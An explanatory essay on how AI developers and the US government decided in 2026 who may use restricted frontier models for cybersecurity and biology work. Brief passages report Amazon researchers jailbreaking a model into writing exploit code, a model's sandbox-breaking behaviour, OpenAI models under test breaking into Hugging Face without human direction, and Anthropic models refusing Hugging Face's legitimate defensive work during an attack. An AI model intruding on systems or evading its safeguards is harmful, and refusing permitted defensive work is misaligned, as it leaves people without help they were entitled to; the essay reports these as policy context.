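# The lack of a shared ethical framework for access to powerful AI

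## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI model?

Restricting access to an AI model means that its developer keeps some people from using the model, or some of its abilities, while others still can. A model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Few users have a copy of this file. Instead, they use a website or an app to send requests over the internet to computers the developer controls, which run the model and send back its replies. The developer can therefore decide who may send requests and which requests the model will answer.

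Restricted release became common in 2026 for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In April Anthropic, the US company that develops Claude, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. Organisations then spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was vetting security researchers for a version of its own model with fewer guardrails. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that, after a suspension, the company restored the next Mythos model to a set of US organisations only with the US government's approval.

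The people who decide who gets access to AI models have not agreed on what they owe to those they admit or turn away, or to those a misused model could hurt. This lack of agreement predates the current models. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, observed three years earlier that no standards body existed to build consensus on responsible release.

### Dual-use capability

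Developers usually defend a restriction by pointing to a dual-use capability, one that serves both protective and harmful ends. The standard example is finding software vulnerabilities, mistakes in a program that let an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read private files. Large programs contain such mistakes. A security team searches its own code for them to make repairs, while a thief may search the same code to write an exploit, a program that uses a vulnerability to break in. Because both are doing the same search, a model that speeds it up helps both.

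Current models are good at finding software vulnerabilities. In a test that Anthropic ran on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, its restricted model Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A test on published flaws may overstate a model's ability, because its training data could have included descriptions of them. The evidence on live software comes from an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, who said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, so the engineer's statement is not independent evidence.

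A dual-use capability can help one side more than the other. Security professionals have long held that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic cites that view as its reason for leaving the search for ordinary vulnerabilities open to everyone. It restricts generating exploits and finding very complex vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find.

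The biological example concerns gene therapy, which sometimes delivers genetic material to a patient's cells inside the shell of a small virus, the adeno-associated virus. Designers who want to alter that shell need to know how each change will affect its assembly. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict this for a set of unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The Mythos-class models, which nobody had explicitly trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. Anthropic worries that the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. It also notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result shows competence at one early step, far short of making a weapon. On a different test in November, Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells, according to Business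 Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

A developer may build a model to serve only good purposes, and somebody else may then retrain it to serve bad ones. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) calls AI dual-use at both levels, the original building and the later retraining. How much retraining matters depends on what the developer has handed over.

### What a developer can grant

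The most common kind of access is permission to use the model. A person sends requests through a website, or a company connects its own software through an application programming interface (API). The developer keeps its safeguards in place (refusals, filters on requests, logging and monitoring) and can close the account at any time.

A developer can also keep the model on its own computers but switch off some of the safety filters for people it has decided to trust. Companies call this a trusted access programme.

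Access to a model's internals is separate from permission to use the model. A researcher may want to know how the model arrives at an answer, which the answers alone do not show. Developers can allow this kind of inspection without giving away the weights. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane suggests that researchers could submit their analysis code and get back only the results, as people already do with private health data. He also proposes special logins with deeper access, and copies of the model from earlier in its training. Outside evaluators and academics are the usual candidates for such access.

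Having a copy of a model's weights gives the most access. Anyone who has the weights can run the model unobserved, retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. The developer cannot take the weights back, and trying to limit who receives them is risky because they can leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service, and somebody leaked the weights twelve days later.

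Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) calculates that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware requires at least eight specialised processors, with an upfront cost of at least $200,000, excluding servers. Renting machines costs less upfront, and some smaller models run on a personal computer. But a university department may be unable to afford to run a model that is free to download, while a well-funded criminal group can, which complicates any claim that open weights give everyone equal access.

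### Where the vocabulary came from

An early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that OpenAI published four sizes of the model over nine months, starting with the smallest, and used the intervals to study possible harms with outside partners. It adds that the approach set off a debate and that some researchers still recommended it. Staging delayed access to the larger versions, but each version was available to everyone once released, and the paper classes GPT-2 as a downloadable model.

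A year later, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private. Approved users reached the model through an API, and companies needed permission to build it into products. OpenAI's rules prohibited some applications, including targeted political advertising. Its motives were partly commercial, as Shevlane says, but it also feared that people would use an open model to mass-produce disinformation.

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, generalized this arrangement into structured access, which means letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them a copy. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and how. Some are built into the software, and others are procedural. For example, a developer who does not want a model to make medical diagnoses could remove medical text from its training data or turn away applicants who plan to use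 it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model, since otherwise anybody could undo the use controls.

Shevlane argues that a developer who can only publish or withhold information has no good way to handle a dual-use technology, because no amount of disclosure allows only the beneficial uses. Anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies, but users could find substitutes online. A developer can avoid the problem by offering the model through a service. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. The developer can also cancel access once harm comes to light, as the building's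 owner can cancel a keycard.

One objection to structured access is that it lets the developer decide who can use the model. Shevlane accepts that this is a problem but denies that technology companies must hold the power, since a neutral third party could make the decisions or governments could regulate them. In the cases he describes, though, the developer decided who got access.

Solaiman's paper supplied the other half of the vocabulary. She placed generative AI systems on a gradient with six levels.

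| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A programmable connection, sometimes with the option to retrain | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
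| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Greater openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit a system but harder for anybody to control its risks, while greater closure concentrates power in the few organisations that can afford to build such systems. At each level from hosted to downloadable access, the developer must also choose whether to open the system to the public or gate it, admitting only selected people. Solaiman treats this choice separately from the level of access, so two systems at the same level can differ completely in who may use them. She points out that gating rests on value judgements. Her example is sexual content, which is acceptable in some cultures and illegal under some local laws, and which a filter may be unable to tell from non-sexual nudity.

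### One model, two products

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved users, and in November it moved both to version 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic says these allow it to offer the model to all users.

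Suppose a hospital engineer has repaired a flaw in the appointment system and wants a working exploit to test the repair. She asks Fable for one. A classifier, a separate AI system that screens for misuse, detects the request and stops Fable from answering. In most Claude applications, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8, replies instead, and she can see the switch. If the hospital had connected through the API, it would have had to set up that fallback itself, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The engineer can report the block as a mistake.

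Her request breaks no rule, because Anthropic's usage policy permits security testing on systems that the user owns or has authority to test. But an attacker could have typed the same words, and the classifier can't reliably distinguish between them. Anthropic says, in describing the safeguards on Fable 5, that legitimate and harmful work of this kind differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. It blocks the whole category until it has better ways to limit such work to people it knows are acting in good faith.

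To get the exploit from Mythos, the hospital has to supply that context in advance by applying to a verification programme with three tiers. The lowest tier covers checking whether a reported vulnerability is real, but developing exploits requires the middle tier, which is open only to organisations. If Anthropic approves the hospital for that tier, Mythos can answer the question that Fable passed on. The programme bars all participants from some conduct, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. Data retention is also a condition of entry, with some exemptions, so that Anthropic can watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

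A biologist asking how to modify a viral shell would have two similar options. Fable blocks most biology research tasks, and the request goes to Opus 5, which Anthropic uses as the substitute because it is less capable in biology than Fable and so less useful to a malicious user. Mythos is available to life scientists through a separate verification programme.

A third route is open to business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan. They can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the repairs. This route limits the task more than it limits who can use the model.

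The safeguards hinder people who mean no harm, and Anthropic has been trying to reduce this. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with a larger drop in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic says that protection is as robust as before. The 55% figure covers all blocked requests and does not measure how many of the remaining blocks affect people like the hospital engineer.

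### The question, and two ways of answering it

The question of access is who may use which capability, for what purpose, under which safeguards, and by whose decision. The hospital, a verified organisation, may develop exploits under monitoring to test its own systems because Anthropic has agreed to it. Changing any of these terms makes it a different case. For instance, the hospital would need separate approval to sell the same testing to other hospitals.

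A technical risk assessment answers part of the question by estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. One example is Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. The scale scores how much a technique adds to an attacker's abilities and how easily others could find and use it. Nobody could defend a restriction without an estimate of this kind, because keeping people from a useful tool requires evidence that the tool is dangerous.

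An ethical framework has to give the people affected by a decision reasons they can examine and dispute. If a hospital and a bank pose the same small risk of misuse and the developer can support only one of them, their risk scores give no basis for choosing. Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. An assessor can estimate both numbers, but they don't determine whether it is fair for security workers and their employers to bear that burden for everyone else's protection. Whether a private company may impose it is a further question about legitimacy, the moral standing to make a decision that binds others. Solaiman also counts a group's loss of opportunity from lacking access as a possible harm in its own right, which an assessment confined to misuse would leave out.

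Anthropic included a safeguard in Fable 5 that made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the restriction visible, as the programmer Simon Willison reported. He welcomed the change, though he would have preferred Anthropic to drop that category of refusals entirely. A better estimate of the danger these requests pose would not have answered the complaint about secrecy, because users who do not know that a restriction exists cannot contest it and have no reason to take their work elsewhere.

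## How do AI companies choose who gets restricted models?

Each company that restricts a model sets its own access rules and judges the applications itself, although the US government now has a say in some decisions. The hospital that wanted a working exploit from Mythos has to satisfy Anthropic, and if it also wants access to OpenAI's nearest equivalent model, it has to apply separately and meet different conditions.

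In 2025, Anthropic let a small number of users have models without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. It vetted them by hand, looking at whether each user's organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policies and how well it protected its information. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask far more applicants much the same questions.

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Fortune (2026), it wanted to release models of the same class widely once it had new safeguards. In March, Anthropic had accidentally published a draft blog post in which it warned that Mythos was far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities and that a wave of similar models would follow.

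Roughly 50 organisations got the model through Project Glasswing and began scanning their own code with it. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said in the same announcement that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. This group included more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware than the first. Many were vendors whose code other companies and governments rely on. Axios put the total at more than 200 companies and governments.

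Anthropic's stated criterion was that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people, but did not explain the estimate in the announcement. The criterion concerns how much damage an attack on the applicant would do, not whether the applicant can be trusted, so it would exclude a small firm with an excellent record. It could also admit a careless firm whose code is widely used, which is presumably one reason newcomers also had to meet security requirements before they got access.

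In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into the top tier of its application programme, without asking them to seek approval again for current models. Organisations that Anthropic chose in the spring therefore keep a level of access that newcomers must go through its most demanding review to get.

### The Cyber Verification Program

In July, Anthropic described the Cyber Verification Program as a free programme for professionals whose legitimate security work its safeguards kept interrupting. The programme then covered only the Opus and Sonnet model families, which are less capable than Mythos, but it has also covered Mythos since October.

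Individuals can apply only for the lowest of its three tiers, Defense Access. An independent researcher has to describe her security work and show a passport or other government photo ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. It also declares that it has some security controls in place, such as multi-factor authentication, and from 15 December it has to stop using long-lived API keys, the passwords that let one program call another.

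The hospital needs the middle tier, Red Team Access, which also covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Under the rules of early December, Anthropic would want four things from it:

- proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate
- the name, lead and approximate size of its testing team
- confirmation that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
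- evidence of the team's skill, such as recognised certifications or a redacted test report

The hospital would also need its sector registry listing, because it operates critical infrastructure. If it has no testing team of its own and hires outside testers, the testing firm has to apply instead.

An established testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months. All applicants for this tier must also attest to controls such as background checks and organisation-controlled devices. Meeting every requirement does not guarantee approval. An approved organisation can give access to at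 most 75 people.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test these systems and explain what work they cannot do in the middle tier. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

Anthropic has published more about what applicants should submit than about why it turns them down. In October it listed five considerations, which included the nature of the work, whether Anthropic can verify it, the tier requested, and the applicant's legal and regulatory environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic could therefore reject an applicant with a clean record because of where it operates, but it named no countries. The company also said it was more cautious about organisations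 that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. By early December Anthropic had removed this list from the programme's page.

Other rules changed over the same two months. In October Anthropic assigned each applicant a tier and aimed to answer within seven business days. By December applicants chose the tier themselves, and the target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand was making Red Team reviews take longer. Specialized Access has no target. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

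Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security company that wants to use Mythos for clients needs a second approval for each service it sells. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the security company's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished, reviewed results. Since the autumn, Anthropic has also accepted applications for some defensive products that customers use themselves, provided the customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

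Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the reasoning behind that limit. The risk is greatest when users have direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards harm. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. For example, a vulnerability repair tool might run Mythos in the background and return suggested patches, without letting the customer request an exploit. Claude Security, the scanning product for Enterprise customers, works on the same principle. This approach lets Anthropic serve many defenders without vetting each one for direct access, though a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used code would also be useful to an attacker.

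### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

Anthropic has published less about how it chooses biologists. When it improved Fable 5's biology safeguards, it conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In August it offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but said those working in biology and chemistry would have to spend them on Opus models for now.

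The Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to close this gap. Anthropic built it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the end of August. Anthropic introduced the programme in a September announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, saying that participants would get Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research, while all other safeguards stayed in place. Only a set of US organisations had Mythos 5.1 at that point, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners. In November the company invited organisations doing biomedical research to apply.

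The September announcement explains what its programme is for, but not what a biologist would need to get access. It has no lists of certificates and controls like the cyber programme's.

### OpenAI's programmes for security work

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would widen the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic then had about 50 partners. OpenAI was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 trained with looser safeguards, while Anthropic was offering a model that the public could not use in any form.

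By June OpenAI had three levels of access, set out in its *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with what OpenAI calls more precise safeguards, for tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches. A smaller group, subject to stronger verification, could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing. OpenAI describes Trusted Access as the governance model for Daybreak, its broader cybersecurity programme. The models have since changed. In November Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with a model called GPT-6 Cyber.

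OpenAI says it weighs four factors: identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor concerns public benefit, as Glasswing's criterion does, so one applicant may get access while another who is equally trustworthy does not. OpenAI does not say how much weight each factor carries or which documents would satisfy it. A commercial agreement alone does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

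As of June, OpenAI's rules did not settle whether a penetration-testing firm could use the model for a paying client who had given permission. The rules allowed users to test someone else's system with the owner's explicit permission, but they also limited access to internal use and barred extending it to third-party customers or customer-facing workflows. Anthropic has a separate approval for managed services, so a firm can at least ask the company whether it qualifies.

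OpenAI disclosed even less when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra was the first model it planned to release that crossed its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning the model can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that only a small group of "alpha testers" would get its full cyber capabilities. A spokesperson said they were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies already in Trusted Access for Cyber, but OpenAI declined to name them. It said it would widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration, but gave no date and no measure outsiders could use to tell when that condition had been met.

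### One applicant for biology access

Suppose an institute develops diagnostic tests for infectious diseases, and ChatGPT's safeguards keep interrupting its work on viral genomes. Its research director decides to apply to OpenAI for fewer restrictions.

The director first has to choose a route. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations access to the company's mainline models. Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable models for biology have to look into GPT-Rosalind instead. A third scheme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. She decides the mainline models will do.

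On the form, she lists herself as the main contact and gives the institute's OpenAI account number, if it has one. OpenAI must be able to verify her identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the institute's behalf. The research purpose must also fit the institution's mission, which is easier for a diagnostics institute to show than for a software company with a new interest in viruses.

The director then ticks whichever of these statements apply to her institute: staff have a way to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel; there are basic controls against insiders, such as periodic reviews of who has access; and a named person is responsible for watching for insider threats and overseeing use of the programme. A large drug company probably already employs such a person, while a small institute may have to give the job to somebody with other duties. The form does not specify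 whether an unticked box disqualifies an applicant. The director also promises to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if she suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

She then accepts the legal terms, which allow the institute to use the programme only for the activities in its approved application. OpenAI's examples are broad, from vaccine development and genomics to regulatory work and supervised teaching. If the institute later moves from diagnostics into vaccines, she has to tell OpenAI, because failing to correct outdated information is a material breach. The institute also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over any use of the institute's credentials that violates the terms. This seems to include use by an employee who acted against her instructions. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this clause are exempt from it.

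Finally, the director declares that her answers are accurate and submits the form. OpenAI sets no deadline for its decision, and it can ask for more documents before it decides and at any time afterwards. If it approves the institute, it can still suspend or end access without a refund. It can also change the terms by posting a new version, which the institute accepts by continuing to use the service.

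Most of these conditions concern the institute's management. OpenAI's published terms do not list any pathogens or techniques as off limits or require a particular level of laboratory biosafety. OpenAI may ask about these things during the review, but the director has not seen the questions and cannot prepare for them.

### The programmes compared

The table shows Anthropic's cyber programme as of early December 2026 and both OpenAI programmes as of June. "Not stated" means the company gives no answer in the programme's published terms or, for Anthropic's life sciences programme, in its announcements. Project Glasswing has no column because its members now belong to the top tier of Anthropic's cyber programme.

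| | Anthropic: cyber | Anthropic: life sciences | OpenAI: cyber | OpenAI: biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may apply | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier | Organisations in biomedical research | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence of identity and purpose | Photo ID or business registration, account of the work, credentials for the middle tier, proof of authority for the top tier | Not stated | Identity checks; details of the organisation and its work on request | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose |
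| Permitted uses | Security work on own systems; client work after separate approval | Professional research and development | Authorised defensive work by internal users | Activities in the approved application |
| Safeguards that remain | Bans common to all tiers, some blocks, all biology safeguards | All safeguards outside the life sciences | Some refusals and blocks, depending on level | Not stated |
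| Monitoring and data retention | 30 days for Mythos by default, with human review of flagged use; some exemptions | 30 days for Mythos by default | No automatic exemption from retention | Customer oversees use and reports misuse within 24 hours; retention not stated |
| Price | Paid plan; Mythos 5.2 from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens | Same price for Mythos 5.2 | Not stated | Not stated |
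| Grounds for withdrawal | Activity that violates policy, at Anthropic's discretion | Not stated | Not stated | Anything OpenAI deems necessary for safety, security or its business |
| Appeal | Not stated; new application after seven days | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the companies running these programmes has described a way to appeal to anyone outside the company. Reapplying to Anthropic helps an applicant who forgot to include a certificate, but not one who thinks the criteria are wrong, because Anthropic judges the new application by the same criteria.

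OpenAI can withdraw access on broader grounds than Anthropic can. Its biology terms let it end access to protect its business, so a customer could lose access without having done anything wrong.

### The reasons companies give

Anthropic's main reason for Glasswing was to give defenders a head start. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. By this reasoning, the organisations with the most widely used code should find and fix their flaws first, and the restriction is temporary. Anthropic said hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

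The general release came sooner than that announcement suggested. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to release the model's cyber abilities widely. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The release is consistent with the earlier statement if Fable's safeguards were strong but imprecise. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests, and it released the model by withholding the abilities that were hardest to police.

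OpenAI emphasises the people its standard safeguards obstruct. It presents Trusted Access for Cyber as a way to reduce friction for legitimate security work, and says its questions to biologists help it tell credible, well-governed users from those without a legitimate scientific need. Earlier, when describing its special access scheme, it acknowledged that its standard safeguards could cause high friction for researchers with beneficial aims.

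That friction can hinder a company under attack. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face without human direction. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but they refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model, according to Forlini. A verification programme can prevent such refusals only for organisations that join before they need it. A two-day review, though quick for a routine application, is slow during an attack, and neither Anthropic's cyber rules nor OpenAI's describe an emergency route.

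### The charge of commercial self-interest

Axios argued in June that selective access gives Anthropic and OpenAI "the best of both worlds". They can earn money from their models' hacking capabilities while keeping those capabilities from criminals, at a time when both were considering going public. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but access to models now also gives them an advantage. The two companies therefore help decide which security firms succeed when they choose who gets access.

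The companies have money at stake. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical revenue stream and has made them a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Anthropic requires a paid plan for its cyber programme. An Enterprise plan is enough for the limited use that Claude Security offers.

Prices are weaker evidence for the charge. Anthropic charges no premium for the restricted model, since Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token (the fragments of text by which developers bill) as Fable 5.2. It also donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations through Glasswing and later set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. But the fund pays out in Claude credits, which bring more developers to Anthropic's product and cost the company less than their face value if running the model costs less than it charges.

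Delay also costs revenue. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale for two months, and OpenAI postponed Astra by some weeks to work on safety. A company interested only in revenue would have had reason to release sooner. But scarcity can make a product more attractive, and organisations were lobbying for access to Mythos Preview throughout those two months.

The stated reasons can be sincere even if the restriction also makes money. A conflict of interest matters most where the company uses its discretion, for example when a competitor applies, or when a large customer and a poorer applicant compete for limited review time. Axios reported no case of either company refusing an applicant for commercial reasons. Outsiders would struggle to detect one, because they rarely learn who was turned down, and OpenAI will not even name those it admitted to the Astra group.

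In biology, Anthropic now develops drugs and also decides who can use its restricted models. In July it bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person biotechnology company that used Claude to coordinate work with 11 outside laboratories. Mithril's treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy became Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026). Infobae does not accuse the company of favouring its own projects, and the purchase may help Anthropic learn where its models fail in real drug development. But a biotechnology firm working on the same diseases would now have to ask a competitor for access to Mythos. When Anthropic introduced its life sciences programme in September, it announced no rule for handling such a case.

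## How do governments decide who gets access?

A government can seek access to a frontier model for itself, to test or use it, and it can influence who else gets access. The US government did both in 2026, mostly through agreements that companies could in principle refuse. But in June it also issued a legal order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

The US government began by testing models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it also made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with few or no safeguards so that evaluators could look for national security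 risks. The agreements covered testing and research, not which customers got access. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the companies cooperated with the White House partly "to avoid more draconian steps".

### The executive order of June 2026

President Donald Trump gave the government a larger role on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary procedure:

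1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides. The decision depends on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities and a threshold that the model must pass.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
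4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get the model early.

The order does not define "trusted partner." It also does not specify whether the government can veto a partner or how long partners have the model before the public gets it. The test measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

The time limit was a compromise. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some officials had likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs before they go on sale. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* points out that both the draft and the signed order rule this out.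 Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company left off a partner list could not sue under it.

Another part of the order aims to widen access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, must make it easier for federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear direction on how to get or use Mythos. CISA still had about three weeks to issue its guidance.

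### The directive against foreign nationals

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order was an export control, a kind of rule that usually keeps sensitive goods and technology from reaching other countries. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

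The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A hospital in Ohio lost Fable along with one in Lyon, although the directive did not bar Americans.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and says that all of them could produce the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable only denied attackers what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, so outsiders have only the company's evidence to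 go on.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases, since it suspects that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

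The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). More than 100 companies and institutions were to get the model, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). Fable 5, which has more safeguards, did not return until 1 July. That order makes sense if officials had more confidence in the chosen users than in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable returned.

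At the time of Lutnick's letter, it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Anthropic later described a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with computing power for testing and research. Lutnick's explanation went beyond the jailbreak. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

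### Who approves the customers?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day as Lutnick's letter, but only to a small group of customers, because the administration had asked it to stagger the release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers first needed clearance from the US government. OpenAI described a looser arrangement in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. The model had stayed below the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own tests, so the company's safety rules were not the reason for the limit.

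OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default". It accepted the step because it thought doing so was the surest way to reach a general release within weeks. The order's framework did not exist yet, so neither OpenAI nor its customers could look up how the government would judge a customer.

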